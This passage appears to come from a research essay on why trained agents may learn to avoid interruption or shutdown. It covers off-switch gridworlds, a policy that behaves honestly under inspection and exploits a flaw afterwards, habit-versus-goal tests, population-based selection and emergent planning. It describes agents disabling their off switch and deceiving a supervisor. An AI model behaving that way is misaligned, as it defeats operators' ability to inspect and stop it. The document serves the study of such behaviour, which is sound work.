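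The evolution strategy's policy completes the task in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a *treacherous turn*, Bostrom's term for a system that cooperates while it is weak or under observation and stops once it can do so safely. None of the value-based methods could have learned this policy. In the simulation, exploiting is worth 1 and completing is worth 0, so a method that ranks actions by what follows from them will always exploit. Completing the task there leads to more reward only in a different state, and only because the supervisor evaluates the whole policy. The evolution strategy found the policy by comparing the total scores of whole policies, though it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other methods.

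Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are the most desirable of the four algorithms here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. I would add that this requires someone to recognize the low score as a sign of a faulty reward function.

### Where the incentive is

The evolution strategy's policy in this environment consists of nine numbers, one for each of three actions in each of three states. They do not predict an inspection or represent a supervisor. The policy still passes the inspection and then exploits the flaw, because the search that set the numbers kept whatever raised the total score. The incentive comes from the search's objective, and even a small table can produce the behavior.

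Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on in the cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, since the designers would have built a different device had they known about the rewiring. By the same test, the process of training a reinforcement learner is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't once it is frozen.

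In the warehouse, the test gives different results for the training process and the trained agent. If the operators stop interrupting and an engineer retrains Empirical Sarsa from scratch, the new table sends the agent straight to the goal, so the training process responds to the operators' rule. An agent with a frozen table keeps its old behavior, so it fails the test. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

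The incentive can also be hard to find in any one part of the training system. A2C is an *actor-critic* method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward they lead to. Kenton and colleagues model a one-step version in which the actor's only objective is to follow the critic's estimates, and the critic's only objective is to make those estimates match the reward. An analyst who treats the critic as the sole agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. But together the actor and critic steer towards states with high reward, and the incentive appears in a diagram of the whole system.

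Langlois and Everitt show that reinforcement learning does not always lead to behaviour that maximises reward when someone can change the agent's actions. Many algorithms rest on simplifying assumptions about the world and produce policies that fit those assumptions even where they are false. This result contradicts a premise of a common argument about shutdown, that reinforcement learning always leads to reward-maximising behaviour, for which they cite Omohundro. They suggest that designers could use such algorithms on purpose to keep an agent unaware of the controls on it. Their proofs, like Orseau and Armstrong's theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, cover only the tabular case, so the suggestion is less certain for large networks.

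### Policy-gradient methods

Developers now train language models with policy-gradient methods, and these are the methods that Langlois and Everitt's theory covers least. REINFORCE changes the policy in the direction

G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed and the second factor is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely. The return is what the agent really collected, with any losses from interruptions included. A2C's detour in 2017 fits this, and Leike and colleagues class policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible.

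The formula also assumes that the policy chose the action a. If the log records the proposed action, and the override depends only on that action and the state, the override is effectively part of the environment and the formula is correct. The method then adjusts the policy towards higher actual reward, much as an evolution strategy does. If the log records the executed action, the formula attributes to the policy actions it didn't choose. Recording the executed action kept Rainbow indifferent to the off switch, but it doesn't guarantee indifference here.

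Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only once, on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1 points. A rule inverted the policy's preferences, so the agent was most likely to execute the options its policy favoured least. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst option 65 per cent of the time and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the best and middle options and averaged −0.54. A policy that chose at random would have averaged 0.

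REINFORCE therefore neither ignored the rule, as Q-learning did, nor learned to exploit it. Langlois and Everitt state that it behaves differently from every other algorithm in the paper, and they leave a precise description to future work. The paper has no theorem about what policy-gradient methods eventually learn under overrides, and it does not test them on the off switch. The direct evidence on whether they disable it is A2C's result in a single gridworld.

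For the environment with the inspecting supervisor, the formula predicts that REINFORCE will end up like Empirical Sarsa, avoiding the real task, if the training log omits the supervisor's simulated run. In that case REINFORCE learns how to act in the simulation only from episodes that the agent itself spends there, and in those episodes exploiting the flaw earns more reward. If the log does include the simulated run, in the same episode as the real task that follows, honest behaviour in the simulation is followed by a return of 3 and exploitation by a loss of 3. REINFORCE would then strengthen honest behaviour under inspection and exploitation afterwards. So for this family of methods, an incentive to look good to an inspector can depend on whether the inspection and the later reward fall within the same training episode.

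## Telling a learned habit from a goal

In an off-switch gridworld, the agent's detour over the button looks the same whether the agent planned it or is repeating what earned reward in training. Psychologists faced this problem with rats much earlier. To distinguish the two, they make the reward worthless, or break the link between the action and the reward, and watch whether the animal changes its behaviour before it can relearn.

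The action is *goal-directed* if the behaviour changes at once, and a *habit* if it carries on. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* defines habits as insensitive both to whether the action still fits the circumstances and to whether the outcome is still worth having.

### Spoiling the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then let one group eat the pellets and injected those rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than a second group, which had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, the group that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less.

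Because the lever gave no pellets during the test, pressing had never brought these rats a pellet they disliked, so they couldn't have learned at the lever that pressing had become a bad idea. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarises later experiments, which found that rats work less for a spoiled reward after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training.

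A rat can also fail the test because it hasn't yet experienced the reward's new value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Eight rats got the injection that made them ill straight after drinking, and eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected straight after drinking performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less often. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions further from the reward change only after the animal has experienced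 the reward's new value.

The warehouse button also comes early in a chain, ten moves before the goal. If an agent keeps pressing it after a change, an experimenter can call the press a habit only after checking that the agent had a way to know about the change.

### A cache and a tree

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a reinforcement-learning explanation of these results. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* recounts that they identified goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning and habits with model-free learning, and suggested that the brain runs both at once. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes the model-based part as a "tree" of the steps that lead from an action to its outcome, and the model-free part as a "cache" of values.

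Spoiling the pellets changes a value at the end of the tree, and the next search uses the new value. The cached value of pressing doesn't change until the animal presses again and gets a bad result.

Daw, Niv and Dayan also explained why practice makes a difference. The cache and the tree each estimate an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and the more certain one controls the choice. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* attributes the cache's uncertainty to limited experience. The tree is also uncertain when experience is limited, but it has a second source of uncertainty that more experience doesn't fix, because no search can follow every branch. The tree therefore tends to control the choice early in training, and the cache later.

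The view that habits are model-free learning is better established than this account of how control passes between the model-based and model-free systems. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls for much more work on the question and describes an alternative in which the model-based system trains the cache by feeding it examples, and so never needs to take control itself. An artificial agent could be built that way too. Its detour would start as a prediction and end as a stored response, so which of the two it was would depend on the stage of training.

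### Avoiding a shock that can't come

Learned interruption avoidance resembles the avoidance of harm more than the pursuit of food. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), Claire Gillan and colleagues tested 25 patients and 25 healthy people. A signal warned that a shock was coming to one wrist, and pressing the correct foot pedal prevented it. The researchers then disconnected one wrist from its stimulator and counted how often people still pressed the pedal for that side.

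After three trials with each signal, the patients did as well as the healthy group, but after another 30 they made more of the useless responses. In a second study, *Functional neuroimaging of avoidance habits in OCD*, Gillan, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues gave a similar task to 37 patients and 33 controls. De Wit and colleagues report that everyone in that study had 40 trials per signal, and that the patients again did relatively badly once the shock was gone.

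De Wit and colleagues tested whether long practice produces avoidance habits in 74 healthy students. One group had two trials per signal and the other had 33. The researchers expected the second group to press more for the disconnected wrist, but it didn't. Four more experiments, which used noise, points and snacks in place of shocks, also found no sign that longer training strengthens habits. Two of them tried to repeat the only published study in which longer training had made people's behaviour more habitual. The researchers suggest that the patients' trouble may lie in weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits. A devaluation test can't separate these explanations, because it shows that the outcome's value no longer governs the action but not why.

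A failed test also doesn't mean that the person lacks the relevant knowledge. To measure belief separately from behaviour, De Wit and colleagues asked participants afterwards how sure they had been that the disconnected side was safe. *Mapping Compulsivity* notes that many patients know their compulsions achieve little and perform them anyway. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, propose that the fears patients report may be a consequence of the habit and not its cause. If they are right, people can sincerely explain why they avoid something and be mistaken about the cause.

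Avoidance also keeps the animal away from the evidence that would end it, because a rat that always escapes in time never finds out that the shock has been switched off. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned over 8 or 20 days to avoid a shock that followed a tone, and both groups avoided it about equally well. The researchers then blocked the escape and played the tone without the shock. When escape became possible again, 37 per cent of the 8-day rats and 75 per cent of the 20-day rats still avoided the tone. More sessions with the escape blocked removed the effect of the longer training.

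### The same test in the warehouse

An experimenter can change the off-switch gridworld in several ways and work out what a planner should do after each change. The table gives undiscounted average returns in the simplified layout used earlier, where the agent enters the interruption tile on its fourth move.

| Change | Route over the button | Direct route | Planner that knows of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
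| None | 38 | −29 | Presses the button |
| Interruptions stop | 38 | 42 | Goes straight |
| The button stops working | −31 | −29 | Goes straight |
| The goal pays nothing | −12 | −54 | Presses the button |
| A frozen agent loses no points | 38 | 19 | Presses the button |
| The goal pays nothing and a frozen agent loses no points | −12 | −6 | Goes straight |

A frozen value table sends the agent over the button in all six cases. A planner gives up the detour in three of them.

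As the fourth row shows, removing the 50 points at the goal is the obvious way to copy the rat experiment, but it would not reveal whether the detour is a habit. The agent still loses a point per step, and 100 points in all if it is frozen, so it has a good reason to get out quickly by the safe route. An experimenter who saw the detour continue might report a habit in an agent that was planning well. The direct route would come out ahead only if the goal carried a penalty of more than 84 points, and at 92 points the agent would do just as well to wander until time ran out.

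The detour protects the agent from two losses, the missed goal and the idle steps. Removing one still leaves the other (fourth and fifth rows), so the planner has a reason to press the button until both are removed.

Stopping the interruptions is the cleanest test, since it needs no change to the rewards. The experimenter has to update the planner, for example by editing its model of the warehouse, because a planner with outdated information would also make the detour. The experimenter also has to observe the agent before it learns any further, or switch learning off.

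With learning left on, the Q-learner could in principle correct itself, but it has the same difficulty as the rats. To find out that the tile is safe while the mechanism is on, it has to walk into the corridor, and at every cell on the way, turning back has the highest value in its table. It therefore needs four random moves in a row in the right direction. If 1 per cent of its moves are random, the chance of that is one in 25.6 billion. With a learning rate of 0.1, it also has to enter the tile 16 times before that move has a higher value than turning back.

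In a training run of a million steps, this habit is effectively permanent. A neural network might lose it sooner, since it could generalise from its many uninterrupted passages through the corridor with the mechanism off. An engineer who didn't want to rely on that could block the avoidance response, as in the treatment that worked on the rats, for example by overriding the agent's moves to send it down the corridor. If the log records the executed moves, a Q-learner learns from them as it would from its own, and after the first 16 trips, further trips spread the higher value estimates back to the fork.

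### Would it have acted differently?

The devaluation test measures the response to one change at a time. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, a definition that covers all such changes.

Their main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse finds it 70 per cent of the time by going right and 30 per cent by going left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, the mouse changes direction. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

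In the warehouse, the training process passes this test and the frozen table fails it. An agent that continues to learn from where it left off falls between the two. Kenton and colleagues imagine measuring its policy after learning has settled, which strictly means after infinitely many episodes. The agent passes by that standard, but at one chance in 25.6 billion, this would take longer than a human lifetime to observe.

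*Two notions of a goal* makes a related point about training cut-offs. If an agent stops learning when its makers deploy it, learning and acting are separate processes, and one can ask about each separately. An agent that learns continually, as people do, learns and acts at the same time, so the boundary is harder to draw.

Language models complicate the matter in a different way, because they can adapt with their weights frozen. In Gallego's experiments, a model attempted the warehouse three times per round and received a one-bit warning whenever it stepped on the button. After each round, it rewrote its own instructions in plain English. Within three rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had switched from the 12-step route to the 8-step one, while the version that reflected only on its reward kept pressing the button. The model and its instructions together had responded to a new consequence of its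 action. But the instructions described the button as a hazard to avoid, and later runs could keep following that rule after the reason for it was gone.

Kenton and colleagues' method also distinguishes what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. The experimenter breaks the link between a quantity and its effects, then checks whether the policy still responds to that quantity. In the warehouse, designers can break this link by coding each stop as a cut-off instead of an ending, and training then no longer produces the detour. Training in this example therefore favors staying in operation only as a means to reward. A system that still avoided interruption after the link was broken would be more worrying, because adjusting the task reward could not remove its reason for doing so.

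The definition concerns only function, which is why *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it. The paper notes that the definition leaves aside what, if anything, the system experiences.

### Does a goal predict it better?

Rerunning a system's training under different conditions is expensive, and an outside observer usually can't do it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a criterion that needs only a record of behaviour. They compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* maps what it has just observed to an action. An *agent* has a goal and mostly chooses the actions that best serve it. The observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them by Bayes' rule:

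P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals on the observer's list, and M_d is their probability averaged over all the devices.

They tested this on an object moving through a maze with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The devices could respond to the object's last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was overwhelmingly favoured. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It was even classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because so few simple rules would have got it there.

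Orseau and colleagues' criterion does not depend on how a system works internally. AlphaGo's policy network is entirely reactive. It picks each Go move directly from the position, with no search. They still regard the network as a strong candidate for the agent description, because describing it as a mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while saying that it tries to win takes a few words.

The warehouse agent with its frozen table gives the same result. Suppose an observer watches one trip across the button and considers four possible goals, one of which is to collect as much reward as possible. All 12 moves are the best available for that goal. Averaged over every possible error rate, the probability of 12 correct moves in a row is 1/13, and dividing the prior among four goals reduces this to 1/52. The device is modelled as a table with a separate entry for each situation and no initial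 preference among the four moves. Each move then has a probability of 1/4, and all 12 together have a probability of about one in 17 million. The odds favour the agent by more than 300,000 to 1, even though the frozen table fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

Suppose the interruptions stop and the observer, knowing this, starts a new record. The two moves towards the button are now mistakes. After one trip the goal still explains the record better, since ten of the 12 moves fit it. But the agent repeats the same two mistakes on every trip. With a table, the observer can predict them with growing confidence, while under the goal they still count as errors. The odds shift towards the device as the agent keeps failing to adapt, and by the eighth trip they are about 27 to 1 in its favour.

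Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may attribute a goal to something that is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe. It also works poorly when there are very few possible actions, because a table with one entry is already as short as any description of a goal. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment. In the warehouse, a planner that believes people still interrupt would therefore make exactly the same eight trips as the frozen table. The observer can't use the record to tell an outdated belief from a habit without knowing what the agent has learned.

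I think the choice of criterion should depend on the question. An observer who wants to know what an unchanged system will do next in familiar surroundings can use whichever description predicts better, and for the table that is often the goal description. To find out what will happen after a change, the observer has to make the change or rely on someone who has.

### Reward as a cause and as a goal

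Both criteria leave open what goal a trained agent has, if any. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reinforcement learner's goal need not be reward, as people often assume it must be. On his view, reward strengthens some of a network's tendencies during training and weakens others. The resulting tendencies may concern doors, buttons or finished tasks rather than reward.

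The essay makes the disputed idea testable by defining a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. If such an agent had been trained with reward for eating pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. It doesn't need to represent reward internally to qualify. This is sensible, because an agent that consists of a table of nine numbers can behave strategically towards an inspector.

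The warehouse agent can face the same choice. If we move the 50 points from the goal tile to a side room and tell the agent, it still goes to the old goal because its table is frozen. The agent isn't a reward optimizer, even though every entry in the table estimates future reward.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports this reply and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. The reply is strongest for systems that search for high-reward actions while they run. Such a planner, given an accurate model of the altered warehouse, will head for the side room. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and its widely used relative PPO.

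That concession resolves much of the disagreement, but not all of it, because developers train language models with these same methods. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "the agent" to mean both the training process and the trained policy. Training selects for reward in either case, but what the policy learned to pursue is an empirical question that we can't answer from the name of the algorithm.

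Even on Turner's view, an agent that doesn't care about reward could have learned a tendency to keep going, or to remove whatever stops it, because episodes in which it did so earned high reward. That tendency might persist after changes to the reward that would have made a reward optimizer stop.

### Whether an operator should care

The difference between a habit and a goal can seem academic to an operator standing at the interruption tile. As long as the warehouse doesn't change, the agent with the frozen table disables the mechanism on every trip, as a planner would, and the operator's attempt to stop it fails every time.

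The distinction matters because warehouses change. If someone moves the button, a frozen table sends the agent to the empty tile where the button used to be, then into the corridor with the mechanism still on. The planner finds the button's new position.

However, the planner is sometimes safer than the habitual agent. When interruptions stop, a planner that has this information leaves the button alone because the detour would lose it 4 points, so its off switch still works. The habitual agent keeps disabling its switch for no benefit. If an emergency came a year later, with no time to give either agent advance notice, the operator could stop the planner but not the habitual agent.

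An agent can also pass the test by looking up a learned response. Suppose a sign by the warehouse entrance gives the day's chance of interruption, and training covers many different values. A table with separate entries for each sign will learn to go straight when the chance is below about 3 per cent and to press the button when it is higher. When the sign changes, the agent changes its route at once, without relearning, so it passes the test even though it has only looked up a different row. To detect this, the experimenter needs a change that training never included, which is harder to find when training is more varied. The experimenter can instead look for the prediction itself inside the network, where researchers have in some cases found planning.

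## When more optimization makes avoidance work like an incentive

If a habit covers only one switch, an operator can get past it by installing a different one. The worry about stronger optimization is that a new switch would stop helping. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Training favours any policy that loses less reward to interruption.
2. In one fixed environment, a stored response is enough to avoid the loss.
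3. When switches, layouts and tasks vary, stored responses fail, and an agent does better by computing consequences.
4. Networks trained without a built-in planner can learn to plan.
5. An agent that has learned to plan will treat interruption as a cost in situations it has never met.

If all five steps hold, a learner's habit of avoiding interruption comes to work like an incentive. When someone changes the switch, the learner finds a way past the new one, because its reward still depends on staying in operation. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others, and it comes from very different systems.

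### Selecting on the reward an agent actually earns

Training does not favour every policy that loses less reward to interruption. If a Q-learner's actions are overridden and its log records the executed moves, it can ignore interruptions completely, however much reward it loses. This indifference comes from the learning rule, but engineers seldom rely on that rule alone. They also train several agents with different settings and keep the ones that score best.

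Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what this kind of selection does to learners designed to ignore the future. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* to a learner if enough training and capacity would lead the learner to that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, the incentive is *hidden*. In the off-switch warehouse, the incentive to press the button is present for every agent, but it stays hidden from a Q-learner under overrides.

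In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and lowers it by a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent using REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so only the current round counted and the agent should have learned to defect. Without an outer loop, it almost always did.

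They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the discount factor had not changed. Learners that happened to cooperate had left themselves better conditions for the next round, so they ranked higher and population-based training copied them. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more common.

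The effect appeared even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation is correlated with high reward when learners are ranked. A similar correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so it mostly received 0 for cooperating after it had cooperated and −½ for defecting after it had defected.

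Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations change what its readers like. Population-based training made readers' interests shift faster and further. When they compared equally accurate recommenders, the extra shift appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong learners exploited their effect on readers' interests.

None of these experiments included an interruption, but the same reasoning applies to the warehouse. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 learns to walk straight into the corridor and averages −29 points, while an agent that presses the button scores 38. If an engineer ranks a population by average points, any agent that has come to press the button will rank near the top. This should also happen with Q-learners under overrides. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee covers the learning rule but not an outer loop that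 ranks the agents, and the ranking includes the points they lose while someone holds them in place.

The more episodes the engineer uses to measure performance, the more reliably the ranking would favour agents that press the button to disable the switch. In a single episode, an agent that takes the direct route has a 50% chance of escaping interruption and scoring 42, which beats the 38 for pressing the button. Over ten episodes, the direct route comes out ahead only if nobody interrupts the agent in any of them, which happens about once in 1,000 sets of ten. Further training would push each copy back towards the direct route, so the result would also depend on how often the engineer selects among the copies.

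As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's good behaviour benefited whichever learner came next. This lowered cooperation to nearly its original level in most tests, but it didn't work for the news service. In the warehouse, it would help only if the swap came after the agent pressed the button and before it reached the corridor.

Training favours avoidance wherever engineers or algorithms compare agents by the reward they actually earn. The warehouse experiments show this directly for some learning algorithms. When the learner itself is indifferent to interruption and the selection happens outside it, the claim is a reasonable inference from tests on other tasks.

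### From one warehouse to many

A stored response is enough in a fixed environment, as the frozen value table shows. If the warehouse has 30 free tiles, an agent that can observe whether the mechanism is on needs values for only 60 situations.

Suppose instead that the button, the interruption tile and the goal can be on any three of those tiles. There are then 24,360 arrangements and about 1.5 million situations. A table learner that trained for a million steps, as Leike and colleagues' agents did, could not visit every situation. A planner needs much less information, because the effects of the four moves and the rules for the button and the interruption tile are the same in every arrangement.

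A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each situation, however. It could learn the rule "walk to the button, then walk to the goal", which is also a stored response and works in most of the arrangements without any prediction.

This rule fails when the detour isn't worth taking. If the direct route still takes 8 steps, a chance p of interruption costs 142p points on average, so pressing the button pays only if the detour's d extra steps cost less:

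d < 142p

At a 50 per cent chance, the agent should accept a detour of up to 70 extra steps, and at 10 per cent no more than 14. A network could learn this comparison as a rule too. But the rules would get longer if the switch were in a locked cabinet, the key were in another room and some keys opened nothing. At some point, working out consequences is presumably easier for a network to learn than a separate rule for every combination. A change from following rules to working out consequences is therefore plausible, but the arithmetic doesn't show at what point it would happen or that training would produce it.

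### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) come closest to proving that varied tasks require knowledge of consequences. Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. The goal may be a state to reach, a series of sub-goals to complete in order, or a choice between two such series. In their example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

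Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in a row. The failure rate δ (delta) limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

The theorem concerns the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. Anyone who can query the agent's policy with different goals can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

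√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose an agent that gets frozen in a warehouse later returns to the start. We could ask it to get frozen either at most 40 times in 100 visits to the interruption tile or more than 40 times. A competent agent pursues the more likely option, so its choice shows roughly whether the true frequency is above or below 40%. Repeating the test with other cut-offs narrows the estimate.

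If an interruption tile has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10 per cent give an error of at most 0.075, so the estimate of that chance would fall between about 43 and 57 per cent. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at a depth of 901 must have learned that chance to the same accuracy.

An otherwise capable agent's model might, however, leave out an operator who interrupts very rarely. If the chance of interruption is 1 per cent, the error at a depth of 101 can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent's behaviour could be consistent with an interruption chance of zero. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited depth or skill need not learn unlikely transitions.

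The theorem assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other. Permanent shutdown violates this condition because no action leads out of it, though a temporary stop can satisfy it. The theorem therefore doesn't directly establish what an agent must know about permanent shutdown. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that observe only part of their environment.

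Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's condition didn't hold. The average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method therefore seems to work for agents that are good on average, even if they don't meet the guarantee on every goal.

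They also proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model. Such an agent can behave optimally in a way that reveals nothing about the probabilities.

The theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses that model to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every goal and state would satisfy the theorem without computing any consequences. So the theorem supports the claim that general agents encode how switches work, but not that they look ahead when they encounter one.

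It also varies the goals within one environment, while the argument about interruption requires the switches and layouts to vary. An earlier result it cites, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, is closer to that case. It shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

### Planning that nobody built in

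The best evidence that model-free training can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such problems, the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC). Its memory has the same layout as the grid, and the network updates it several times before each move. It has no built-in model for predicting what a move will do.

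The network nevertheless behaved much like a planner. It rivalled systems with built-in planning and did better with extra time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7 per cent improvement in the share of puzzles solved when the network processes the opening position ten times before moving. But a large collection of habits could conceivably benefit from extra time too.

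In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside a DRC they had trained for 250 million steps. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

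Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and received the network's activity for a single square, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that received the puzzle instead. Across the whole grid, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the predicted routes became more accurate during the wait.

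To test whether these routes determined the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the network's memory along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often this made the agent solve the puzzle by the long route, compared with adding random patterns of similar size.

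| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so a few of those patterns worked quite often. The probes' patterns still worked much more reliably, and the agent followed the altered plan over many moves.

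Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans were easier to read tended to gain more from extra time before moving. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the plans and the planner-like behaviour developed together.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how another DRC constructs its plans. Individual parts of its memory, which they call *path channels*, mark the squares where the agent or a box will later move in a particular direction. The network's weights extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which can travel back along a route and erase it, so that another route replaces it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

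They checked this by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the 37 others reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. Four other networks trained from different random starts had the same main components. They also used this understanding to get a network trained on 10-by-10 grids to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle, by strengthening its path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

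Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plans don't exactly reflect the training reward. The network loses 0.1 points for every step in Sokoban, but its path channels don't record a route's length. It usually selects short routes because they connect a box to a target first. The researchers regard this as a learned goal that differs harmlessly from the reward.

In the warehouse, a difference like that could matter more. A network of this kind might learn to treat the interruption tile as a wall. It would then plan around the tile in any layout, without estimating how likely a stop is or how many points it would lose, and might take a long detour to avoid a 1 per cent risk. Such an agent would compute its routes, but it would still avoid the tile because of a stored response.

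The claim that networks can learn to plan without a built-in planner therefore has strong support, but from a narrow range of cases. A DRC's memory has the same shape as its puzzle, and agents that don't look ahead do badly at Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

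### Whether a planner would avoid an unfamiliar switch

A network that can plan doesn't necessarily plan to stay on. Several theorems are meant to show that it probably would, by counting the goals it might have.

Alexander Turner, who later wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, published the best known of these with colleagues in 2021. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises the result in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In a simple case, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of three rooms and stay there. If the four outcomes give four different rewards per step, there are 24 ways to assign those rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that maximises reward stays on in the other 18.

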